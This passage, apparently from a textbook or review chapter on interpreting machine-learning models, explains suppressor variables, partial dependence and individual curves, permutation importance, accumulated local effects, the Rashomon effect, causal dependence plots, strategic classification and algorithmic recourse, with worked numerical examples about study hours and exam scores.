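Later studies found the same difficulty in some newer methods for explaining machine-learning models. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods attributed importance to suppressors, but cautioned that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for a two-input classifier. The gradient (the slope of the prediction in each input), partial dependence and the shuffling method all gave the suppressor a nonzero importance, while the covariance method gave it zero.

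The example with S and D gives the same results. Partial dependence on X2 falls by 1 for each unit increase in X2, and shuffling X2 among the cases raises the error from 0 to 2. Both numbers correctly describe the function X1 − X2, and they mislead only someone who takes them as evidence that X2 and the outcome are associated.

In an April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list eleven methods that can assign importance to suppressors. Shapley values are among them, though whether they do so may depend on how they are defined. The paper argues that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is associated with the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model then uses age to determine whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. A doctor who learned that age was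 "important" might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common at some ages than at others. Likewise, a high importance for gender may mean only that the model uses it to remove gender-related variation from another input.

That requirement is too strict for some purposes. *cc-Shapley* points out that variables can together carry information that none of them carries alone, and leaving X2 out of the model above raises the error from 0 to 0.5. Gender also has an input effect, since two people who differ only in that entry receive different predictions. An importance of zero for X2 correctly describes its association with the outcome but not its role in the function.

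*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the covariance idea to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates the model with a linear one near a single case and then converts the linear model's weights. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods and assigned importance to fewer features unrelated to the outcome.

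A newer experiment suggests that suppression may not be the main problem with images. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. In a second version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third, none did. The researchers then used five popular methods to score how important each pixel was to the networks' predictions.

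Whether a test picture contained the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the mark had been a useful or a useless clue in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Even networks that had never seen a watermark produced high scores for it. This may not be an error, because an unfamiliar mark can alter a prediction, and these networks did become slightly less accurate when it appeared. But that explains less easily what happened when Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical coding of brightness and retrained the networks. The networks performed as well as before, yet for three of the five methods, the watermarked area now mostly received less importance than the same area without the mark. Such scores are unreliable evidence about associations, and they may not describe the function well either.

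### Associated variables with no weight

Suppose an analyst adds the library log to the model that already has hours, mastery and motivation. The best model is still −X + 2M + 3Z. The log gets a coefficient of zero because it contains no information about the score beyond what the true hours provide, even though students whose log is an hour higher score 1.67 marks more on average. If the school loses its record of true hours and the analyst retrains the model without them, the log's coefficient becomes −1/3, because the log now helps to estimate the missing hours.

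Among Hoaglin's 22 cars, an extra 100 pounds of weight goes with 0.22 more gallons of fuel per 100 miles. When the model also includes engine size, the coefficient of weight drops to 0.04. Engine size alone explains 71.3 per cent of the variation in fuel use, and adding weight raises that only to 71.5 per cent. With so few cars, however, the 95 per cent interval for the smaller coefficient runs from −0.18 to 0.26, which still includes the original 0.22, so the drop doesn't show that weight has no effect on fuel use.

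A variable's Shapley value also need not reflect how useful the variable is for prediction. Ma and Tourani (2020) show in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* that removing a variable with a high Shapley value need not make predictions worse, and that removing one with a low value can make them worse.

### Why associations shift

An association can change even if the effect of studying stays the same. In the study-hours example, the 2.5 marks consist of 1 mark from studying and 1.5 from the motivation that goes with it, and the 1.5 depends on who studies long hours. At a school where jobs and family duties vary more, the noise in hours might have variance 4 instead of 1. Motivation would then account for only a fifth of any surplus in hours, and the association would fall to 1 + 3 × 1/5 = 1.6 marks.

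A change of policy can even reverse the sign of the association. Suppose the school assigns extra study sessions to its least motivated students, so that X = −Z + noise and the other equations stay the same. Students who study one hour more than average are now half a unit below average in motivation, and the association becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Making everyone study an hour more would still raise the average score by 1 mark.

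The old model with hours alone, 2.5X, fails badly under the new policy. Its mean squared error rises from 9.5 to 27.5, whereas predicting the average score for everybody would give 10. The three-input model keeps its error of 1, because its inputs are all the direct causes of the score in the example and the policy changed only how students come to study. Testing the hours-only model on more students from before the change would not have revealed the problem. As the statistician Terry Speed puts it in a passage that Gelman quotes, if future data may differ from past data in unknown ways, "nothing, including cross-validation, will save us". (Cross-validation means fitting a model on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest.)

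Clark and colleagues produced such shifts deliberately. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random picture from one class above a random picture from the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Networks trained on pictures in which most dogs had a watermark scored 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats. In a second study, on animals and vehicles, the clue was the picture's overall brightness, and the score fell from 0.97 to 0.64. Networks trained on pictures whose brightness was unrelated to the class scored between 0.89 and 0.90 on every version of the test.

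## Entering different values into a model

Entering a new value is an experiment on the model. A school can repeat it with the same student's record as often as it likes, whereas the student can't return to the start of term and prepare for the same exam again. If two runs differ only in the number of hours entered, that number must have caused any difference between the predictions.

Estimating the effect of an action from ordinary data requires assuming that no unmeasured confounder distorts the comparison. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, points out that this assumption holds automatically for a prediction, because a prediction depends only on the inputs. The analyst therefore doesn't need a causal graph to study how the inputs affect the prediction.

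The procedure would work just as well on a model trained on false records, so we can't learn anything about the world from its results alone. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) make this distinction about their own method in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They intervene by scrambling an input and measure the effect on the model's performance, whereas causal inference usually studies effects on outcomes in nature.

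### From one case to an average

The simplest procedure changes one entry for one case. If student i has mastery mᵢ and motivation zᵢ, the effect of changing her hours from x to x′ is

f(x′, mᵢ, zᵢ) − f(x, mᵢ, zᵢ).

This calculation involves no averaging. In a curved model, the result may hold only for this student and these two values.

Individual conditional expectation curves, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, cover a whole range of values. The analyst takes one case, keeps its other entries, enters one value after another for the chosen input and plots the predictions:

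ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, mᵢ, zᵢ).

Repeating this for every student gives one curve per student. Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is the average of these curves:

PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, mᵢ, zᵢ),

where n is the number of students and Σ means adding up over all of them. The average takes in every student's mastery and motivation, regardless of how long that student actually studied.

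Four invented students are enough to do the calculation by hand. The model is again −x + 2m + 3z, and all values are deviations from the average.

| Student | Hours | Mastery | Motivation | Prediction | With 1 hour entered | With 2 hours entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Clara | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −6 |
| David | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |
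| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

To find the partial dependence at x = 1, we enter 1 hour for all four students. Anna's prediction becomes −1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, and the others become −2, −5 and −1. The four predictions add up to −4, so their average, PD(1), is −1. Entering 2 hours gives PD(2) = −2. The last two columns also give two points on each student's individual curve. Every curve falls by 1 between 1 and 2 hours because hours are a separate term in this model.

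When the effect of one input depends on another, the average can hide that effect. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in X₂ if a third variable is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. Both situations are equally common. The partial dependence of a model trained on these cases was almost flat, as though X₂ hardly mattered, but the individual curves divided into a rising and a falling group.

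The same thing happened with real data on Boston-area house prices. In a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), the age of the homes in a district made little difference to the predicted price on average. But the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few. Goldstein and colleagues made this easier to see by shifting all the curves to start at the same point.

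### Permutation importance

Breiman's shuffling method, usually called permutation importance, measures lost accuracy. It is the model's average error after the shuffle, without retraining, minus its original error:

(1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(x*ᵢ, mᵢ, zᵢ)) − (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, mᵢ, zᵢ)).

x*ᵢ is the value student i receives in the shuffle, and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between score and prediction. The analyst averages over students and, if the procedure is repeated, over shuffles. Fisher and colleagues divide the two errors instead of subtracting them and call the ratio "model reliance". In the three-input model, shuffling hours raises the error from 1 to 5, so the difference is 4 and the ratio is 5.

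*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected increase in squared error from permuting an input is twice the squared coefficient times the input's variance. For hours, this is 2 × (−1)² × 2 = 4. A coefficient of +1 would give the same result, so permutation importance does not show the direction of an input's effect.

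Unlike the other procedures, permutation importance needs the actual scores, and it can miss real input effects. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another random number. The model had so little data that it picked up chance patterns, and its predictions depended on many of the inputs. On new data, permutation importance was about zero for all 20 inputs because the model had no accuracy to lose. Changing one of the inputs it depended on could still have changed a prediction.

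### Entered values and real cases

Where a model fits well, its input effects match the differences between similar students. But such a comparison requires students at both points.

Suppose we enter 2 for Clara's study hours, meaning two hours more than average. Her mastery is two units below average, but students who study that much have a mastery two units above average, on average. Only about one in 30,000 of them has a mastery as low as hers, so few schools would have anyone to compare her with. The prediction of −6 is still correct because the model has exactly the right form. A flexible model trained on a few hundred students could predict almost anything for her.

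Some combinations of input values never occur. Suppose two school offices record study hours without error, so that their columns, X and H, always agree. No student has X = 2 and H = 1, so the average score of such students is undefined. A model with both columns as inputs still returns a number for these values, so the input effect of X exists even though no two students with the same H differ in X.

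One could avoid such combinations by averaging the predictions only over students who actually studied about x hours. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls the resulting graph a marginal plot. For the three-input model, it rises by 2.5 per hour, the same as the co-occurrence. If the library log were an input with a coefficient of zero, its marginal plot would still rise by 1.67 per logged hour. Molnar and colleagues describe methods that change one input independently of the rest as true to the model but not to the data. Methods that account for the relationships among inputs are true to the data but not to the model.

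### The objection from impossible inputs

Hooker and Mentch argue that analysts should stop using permutation importance, partial dependence and individual curves on flexible models with related inputs. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat Mase and colleagues' examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. For such combinations the model has to extrapolate, predicting for inputs far from any it was trained on.

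Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends on ten inputs through a linear equation with known coefficients. When the inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the inputs correctly. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still ranked all ten correctly, but the forests and neural networks did not. They ranked the two correlated inputs above three others with the same coefficient, and often above an input whose coefficient was 20 per cent larger.

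A smaller simulation shows how the error arises. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, x₂ has no influence, and the two inputs are so closely related that the data lie along a diagonal. Shuffling x₂ creates cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, in a corner of the graph without data. There, each tree in the forest averages training cases from one end of the diagonal or the other, and x₂ can affect which end. Neural networks' predictions in the empty corners instead vary greatly from one training run to the next.

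The forest does respond to x₂ in that corner, so permutation importance is not wrong about the forest. The objection is therefore strong when permutation importance is used to learn about the world, but much weaker when it is used to learn about the function. The three-author version of the paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), gives what is needed to avoid the problem in its subtitle: "variable importance requires at least one more model".

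The result for linear models doesn't extend to models that multiply inputs together. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with such products to the Boston data, and it explained about 92 per cent of the variation in prices in a test set. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large homes raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price everywhere would give a squared error of only about 84, so the shuffled inputs must have produced absurd predictions. When the researchers allowed only shuffles that preserved the relationships among the inputs, the increase fell to 0.72. Shuffling affected a random forest trained on the same data much less.

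### Remedies and their costs

Accumulated local effects are Apley's alternative to partial dependence, which he later published with Jingyu Zhu. The method only ever moves a case a short distance:

1. Divide the range of the input into intervals with equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, enter the upper and then the lower end of the interval, keep the other entries, and subtract the two predictions.
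3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

As a formula, before the shift,

ALE(x) = Σₖ (average over cases i in interval k of [f(upper endₖ, othersᵢ) − f(lower endₖ, othersᵢ)]).

In the three-input model, the curve for hours falls by 1 per hour. A student's mastery and motivation stay the same when only the hours entered change, so they cancel out in the difference between the two predictions. They don't cancel out in a marginal plot.

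Apley tested accumulated local effects on 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree overestimated the outcome where x₁ was low and x₂ was high, a region without data. Partial dependence was therefore much too high for low values of x₁, while accumulated local effects came close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂. Accumulated local effects also take less computation, because they need two predictions per case, compared with 50 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points.

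However, the curve may not describe any individual case. Suppose the model is x₁ × x₂ and the two inputs are positively correlated. For any one case, the prediction follows a straight line in x₁ with slope x₂. The slopes tend to be negative for cases with low x₁ and positive for cases with high x₁, so joining the local averages produces a U-shaped curve, while the partial dependence curve is flat. Apley suggests that the U-shape may be more revealing, but considers the debate largely academic because neither curve should be read alone when inputs interact so strongly. Both are poor guides to how one person's prediction would change, and an individual curve is better for that purpose.

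When computing permutation importance, an analyst can avoid most impossible combinations by shuffling an input only among cases with similar values of the other inputs. In the three-input model, this raises the error from 1 to 2, instead of to 5. But the restricted shuffle measures something different. In Fisher and colleagues' example of predicting promotions from age and wealth, it measures only the information that wealth provides beyond age. Two inputs that contain almost the same information can therefore both appear unimportant, even if the model depends heavily on them.

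Borgonovo and colleagues give figures for this in Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation. With a correlation of 0.9, the true restricted importance of x₁ is 0.033, while that of an input with half its coefficient is 0.044. The restricted shuffle also requires a model of how the inputs are related, and the result can depend heavily on that model. For the zoning column in the Boston data, one restricted method gave an importance of 0.72 and a second gave 54.

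Retraining the model without the input, or with the input shuffled, also avoids impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch did this for a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and temperature dropped from one of the more important inputs to one of the less important. But a retrained model is a different function, so its accuracy shows how well the other inputs predict rentals, not how the original forest used temperature.

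### When odd inputs are the point

An auditor may want the predictions that Hooker and Mentch want to avoid. Suppose a loan applicant types her yearly income into the field for monthly income, or invents a figure that doesn't fit the rest of the form. The lender's model will return a prediction even if its training data contained no such case. Molnar and colleagues accept that extrapolation can be the correct choice for studying how sensitive a model is outside its data, and Fisher and colleagues say that one use of importance measures is to find situations in which a model may fail.

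Methods that stay close to the data are too limited for this purpose. Hooker and Mentch themselves note that if a prediction jumps at a threshold far from all observed cases, slopes measured at those cases will not reveal the jump. Accumulated local effects can miss it for the same reason.

Permutation importance isn't ideal for an auditor either, since it combines plausible and impossible cases in one number. Individual curves can show the two separately. In some of their graphs, Hooker and Mentch draw each curve as a solid line where the value is plausible given the case's other inputs, and as a broken line elsewhere. They knew the plausible range because they had generated the data. An analyst working with real data would have to estimate it.

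### Equally accurate models with different input effects

When the duplicate columns X and H are the only inputs, the models 2.5X, 2.5H and 5X − 2.5H make the same predictions for every real student, so they are equally accurate. But if someone adds an hour to column X and leaves H unchanged, the prediction rises by 2.5 in the first model, 0 in the second and 5 in the third. Each number is the correct input effect for its own model, so no amount of data on students could show that only one of them is right.

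Exact ties like this are rare, but near ties are common. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. The tied models make much the same predictions but give different explanations. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, which refers to "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

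Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on an input within a Rashomon set, which contains every model of a chosen type whose error is at most a small amount above that of a reference model. Closely related inputs widen this range, since a model can predict well using either one. According to *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), researchers can now compute or approximate such sets for decision trees, risk scores and some other types of model.

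The range can also help with a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by training their own models to reproduce its scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of their accurate models relied on these variables as much as COMPAS did.

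Partial dependence can also differ between models with similar accuracy, so the direction of an input's effect can depend on which model is chosen. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) automatically trained many models on 35 datasets and kept those with an error within 5 per cent of the best. For forest fires, 21 of 22 models qualified. In the best model, the predicted damage fell slightly as temperature rose, but the average curve of all 21 rose clearly.

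The broader figures are harder to interpret. Cavus and colleagues drew a 95 per cent confidence band around the average curve and checked how much of the best model's curve lay inside it. The share was below 70 per cent in 15 of the 29 datasets with a result. But the band shows uncertainty about the average curve, not the spread of the models' curves, so a typical model can lie outside it. The band also tends to narrow as more models qualify, which may partly explain why the share was lower in datasets with many good models.

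Models that give the same outputs on familiar cases can give different ones when conditions change. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies, which are rules for choosing one action after another. Policies that behaved identically in the original setting differed in which inputs influenced their choices, and they behaved differently once the setting shifted. Auditors therefore have reason to examine the particular model a company uses and to repeat the examination after every retraining.

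Someone who wants to learn about the world also needs several models, because a single model can reflect chance patterns in its training data. Molnar and colleagues trained forests on samples of 100 cases in which one input had no effect on the outcome. The partial dependence curve for that input changed from sample to sample, and a single curve could easily suggest an effect that did not exist. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) therefore computes the curve for every model in a Rashomon set and treats agreement among the curves as strong evidence of a stable feature of the phenomenon.

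When several models agree on a pattern, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but their agreement doesn't show what would happen if someone acted on it. With enough data, accurate models that use hours, mastery and motivation will all give an input effect of about −1 for hours among typical students, even though the action effect is positive.

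## Acting in the world: effects on the outcome and on the score

An action effect includes consequences that an input effect leaves out. When a student actually studies for another hour, she learns more and gets more tired, and both affect her exam score.

### Total and direct effects

A student deciding how long to study needs to know the total effect of an extra hour, +1 mark, because she can't get the learning (+2) without the tiredness (−1). The separate effects matter to someone who can change one of them. If the school moved evening study sessions to the morning and they no longer tired anyone, an extra hour would add 2 marks.

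A direct effect can depend on the value of the mediator. Suppose tiredness does less harm to students who know the material well, so that the direct effect of an hour is −1 + 0.5M. An hour then directly lowers the score of a student with average mastery by 1 mark and has no direct effect on the score of a student with M = 2. An analyst can compute a controlled direct effect by holding everyone's mastery at one chosen value, or a natural direct effect by leaving each student's mastery at its actual value and averaging the results. In the original example, both effects are −1.

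### The action behind the change

"Raise X by one" doesn't yet describe an action. The extra hour can come about in several ways, and the exam score may respond differently to each:

| How the extra hour comes about | Mastery | Motivation | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student decides to study longer | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The school forces her to, and she learns half as much | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| She rereads pages she knows by heart | 0 | 0 | −1 |
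| A career plan raises her motivation, so she studies longer | +1 | +1 | +4 |

The last row gives the effect of motivation, which has other consequences besides the hour. The second and third rows break the equation M = X + noise, under which an hour produces the same amount of learning however it comes about. Statisticians call the corresponding assumption consistency, and it is easy to overlook when a variable has a familiar name. For example, QRISK, a British model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, uses body mass index as an input. Exercise, surgery and serious illness can all lower body mass index, but we wouldn't expect them to have the same effect on the heart.

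Estimates from real data raise the same issue. Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner's figure of 0.360 grade points comes from study hours that students lost to a roommate's video games. A college that introduced compulsory study halls could not count on the same gain per hour.

### One action, two targets

An action can change the exam score, the prediction or both. When a student decides to study an hour longer, her exam score rises by 1 mark whichever model the school uses. In the model with hours and motivation, X + 3Z, X rises by 1 and Z stays the same, so her predicted score rises by 1. In the model with hours and mastery, 0.5X + 2M, her decision adds 0.5 through hours and 2 through mastery, so her predicted score rises by 2.5.

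The second model overstates her gain by 1.5 marks because it uses long hours as a sign of motivation. That works for students who chose their hours in the usual way, but this student hasn't become more motivated. For this model, "the effect of an hour" could mean +0.5 (the effect of entering it on the prediction), +2.5 (the effect of studying it on the prediction) or +1 (the effect of studying it on the exam).

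The effect on the prediction is easier to find than the effect on the exam result. An analyst knows the model's formula, so she only has to learn how the inputs affect one another. To find the effect on the exam result, she also has to learn how the inputs affect that result.

### Causal dependence plots

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, proposed a graph that shows how an action changes a prediction. Their main example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' average starting salary S, in invented units. P is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.5, and the other two follow structural equations:

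- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly and predicts F − P². For a school with P = 1 and F = 2.1, it predicts 1.1. If an analyst enters 1.2 for income and leaves funding unchanged, the prediction drops to 2.1 − 1.44 = 0.66.

A causal dependence plot also accounts for the effect of income on funding. The funding equation gives 2 for this school at its present income, 0.1 below its actual funding, so its noise term is 0.1. At an income of 1.2, its funding would be 2 × 1.728 + 0.1, or about 3.56. Entering both new values into the model gives a predicted salary of about 3.56 − 1.44 = 2.12. Entering only the higher income lowers the predicted salary by 0.44, whereas actually raising incomes would raise it by about 1.02.

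To get a total dependence curve, we repeat the calculation for every school at many incomes and average the results at each income. Between incomes of 0 and 1.5, this curve rises by 4.5 for the exact model, while the partial dependence curve falls by 2.25. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence and individual curves always show natural direct effects on the prediction.

A fitted model can also get the direct effect wrong. A random forest trained on data from these equations had a partial dependence curve that rose slightly with income, although the direct effect of income on salary is negative. Income and funding rise together in the data, so the forest could predict salaries well without separating their effects. The forest's total dependence curve rose much more steeply and was closer to the true total effect.

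The direction of an input's effect on the prediction can also reverse in real data. A neural network predicted the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others. Its prediction fell as a protein called PKA increased with the other inputs fixed, but rose when the proteins that PKA affects could change in response.

Loftus and colleagues show that a wrong causal model of the inputs can make the plot's curves misleading even when the predictor fits well, and they suggest drawing the plot under several candidate causal models when the right one is in doubt. A total dependence curve also need not match the effect on the outcome. For the model with hours and mastery, the curve would rise by 2.5 per hour of study, while the exam score would rise by 1.

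### A teacher's reference

Some inputs have no effect on the outcome. Suppose a college doesn't see the exam scores but receives a reference from each student's teacher, who has marked the exam. The rating in the reference is W = Y + noise, where the noise is independent of everything else and has variance 1.

The exam score has variance 22, so the reference has variance 23. The best prediction from W alone is 22/23 × W, or about 0.96W. Its mean squared error is also 22/23, slightly below the error of 1 for the model that uses hours, mastery and motivation. If only accuracy mattered, the college should predict the exam score from the reference rather than from all three of its causes.

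Now compare three things a student might do:

| Action | Exam score | Prediction from X and Z | Prediction from X and M | Prediction from W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study one more hour | +1 | +1 | +2.5 | +0.96 |
| Falsely report one more hour | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Persuade the teacher to add one mark to the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.96 |

The second row contains the input effects of hours, since a false report changes only the entry. In the third row, the prediction rises by 0.96, but the effect on the exam score is zero. Students whose references differ by one mark also differ by 0.96 marks in the exam on average, so co-occurrence, the input effect and the effect on the prediction all agree here.

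### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists call the study of such responses strategic classification. An early paper, *Strategic Classification* (2015), describes a game between two players, one who publishes a rule for classifying people and one who adapts to it. The paper defines gaming as the use of methods that bring an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, replaced this with a causal definition. A response is gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, and improvement if it also changes the outcome for the better. Persuading the teacher is therefore gaming, and studying is improvement. For a whole population, they define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

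I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most students try to influence their teachers and only a few study much harder. The definition doesn't settle whether gaming is wrong. Miller and colleagues mention the view that people may legitimately game a rule that affects them to gain some control over it.

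A rule can encourage improvement even if its inputs don't cause the outcome. If a student wants a better reference, and an extra hour of study is less trouble than getting the teacher to add a mark, she will study, and her exam score will rise. Miller and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a rule based only on an effect of the outcome leads to improvement when people find it easier to change the cause along with the effect than to change the effect alone.

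Conversely, a rule based only on causes can mislead people. A student who studied less because of the −1 in the three-input model would do worse in the exam.

Designing a good rule thus requires knowing what causes what, and Miller and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose an analyst knows that the reference and the exam score are directly linked, but not which affects the other. She asks for a rule that would raise exam scores if students could freely change their references but nothing else. Such a rule exists exactly when references affect scores. Anyone who can always find such a rule, or tell that none exists, can therefore work out the direction of every arrow in a graph with one question per link. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect, which is true in a wide class of models but not in all.

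To be safe, a college could use only causes. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is worthwhile. In its example of a bank, income affects repayment, while education may only reflect a background that affects both. If hidden factors can change the outcome only within a limited range of the causes, and applicants can improve enough to get beyond that range, some rule based on causes alone makes no errors once everyone has adapted. The rule sets a demanding threshold, and people who fall short improve until they meet it. Outside these conditions, leaving out informative inputs increases error. A college that replaced honest references with hours and motivation would raise its mean squared error from 0.96 to 5.

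In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that the chance of a good outcome for given inputs stays the same after people change those inputs. This lets them avoid sorting inputs into causes and non-causes, which often requires knowledge that is missing. For the reference, the assumption would mean that a student who talks her teacher into an extra mark does 0.96 marks better as a result in an exam she has already taken. Shrivastava and colleagues defend the assumption for inputs that represent skills or substantive credentials, where it may be reasonable. But it treats a co-occurrence as an action effect, so records from before anyone adapted can't show whether it holds.

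### Advice to rejected applicants

Recourse is advice to a person whom a model has turned down about what to change in order to succeed next time. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, compare three methods. Each looks for the cheapest change that meets a condition:

- A counterfactual explanation requires that the model accept the new entries.
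- Causal recourse requires that the model probably accept the person after the action and its consequences.
- Improvement-focused recourse requires that the person probably be qualified after the action.

The three conditions concern an input effect, an action effect on the prediction and an action effect on the outcome.

The paper *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argued for recommending actions instead of changes to a model's inputs, because actions have downstream effects that changing the inputs ignores. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the difference with a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the counterfactual explanation is that she would qualify if she earned 0.5 more. But if she spends a share α of any extra income, she needs to earn 0.5/(1 − α) more. That is 1 if she spends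 half of the extra income and 2.5 if she spends four fifths, and no raise is enough if she spends all of it.

The difference between the second and third conditions matters when easy changes affect only the prediction. König and colleagues give the example of a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid. Cough drops may get a visitor past the screening, but they don't cure an infection. They also ran simulations with a model that predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both older methods produced recommendations for every rejected applicant to polish their GitHub profile, and almost none became qualified. Improvement-focused recourse produced recommendations to get a degree or gain experience.

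Following such advice takes more effort. König and colleagues also gave their method correct causal knowledge, which is rarely available in practice. But the advice can guarantee a minimum chance of acceptance. If an action makes a person qualified with probability γ, the model's predictions remain accurate on average, and the model accepts anyone who scores above a threshold t, then it will accept the person with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 0.9.

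Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse for a particular person without the true structural equations. With only the causal graph, one can estimate the average effect of an action on similar people.

Even the equations may not be enough, because circumstances change between attempts. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later after going to office hours. Her sleep and stress may have changed, though her ability is much the same. In the study-hours example, the student with X = 1.5, M = 1 and Z = 1 would have scored 5.5 with two more hours of study. If she puts in those hours for a retake and still has the poor textbook, the best forecast is still 5.5. If she has an average textbook instead, the best forecast is 6.5.

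### When people's responses change the model

Advice can also fail because many people follow it. Suppose the college's applicants start persuading their teachers to raise their reference marks, and the marks they gain have a variance of 21 and are unrelated to their exam scores. The variance of the references rises from 23 to 44. A retrained model then has a slope of 22/44 = 0.5 instead of 0.96, and its mean squared error rises from 0.96 to 11. If every applicant gained the same number of marks, the slope would stay the same, but the retrained model would subtract those marks from everyone, so no applicant would benefit.

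König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied this problem with simulations and a model of first-year college grades fitted to real data. They made it easier to change an effect of the outcome than a cause, and retrained the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of these people fell by nearly 80 per cent under counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, but did not change under improvement-focused recourse.

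Applicants who really improve may still be rejected. In one of the paper's constructed examples, 55 per cent of applicants with a degree are qualified. The model rejects people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. If they then get a degree, only about 18 per cent of them are qualified, because they were less able to work independently from the start. After retraining on data in which a fifth of the cases are like these, the model rejects everyone with a degree. This can happen because the original decision depended on GitHub activity, which is an effect of being qualified.

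In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) account for people's responses to a model when training it. They use one equation for how an action changes the inputs and another for how it changes the outcome. Opening dummy credit card accounts, for instance, can raise a credit score without making the holder more likely to repay. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people don't respond too strongly. In tests on credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to manipulate inputs that don't affect the outcome. The results cover only linear models and one standard form of cost.

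### How to learn an action effect

The most direct way to learn an action effect is a randomised trial. A school could toss a coin for each student and ask those who get heads to study an hour more. The two groups would then have the same motivation on average, and the same background in every other respect, including factors nobody has thought of. The expected difference in their exam scores is 1 mark. If the school also runs its models on the students' new records, the same trial shows the effect on each model's prediction, for example 2.5 for the model with hours and mastery.

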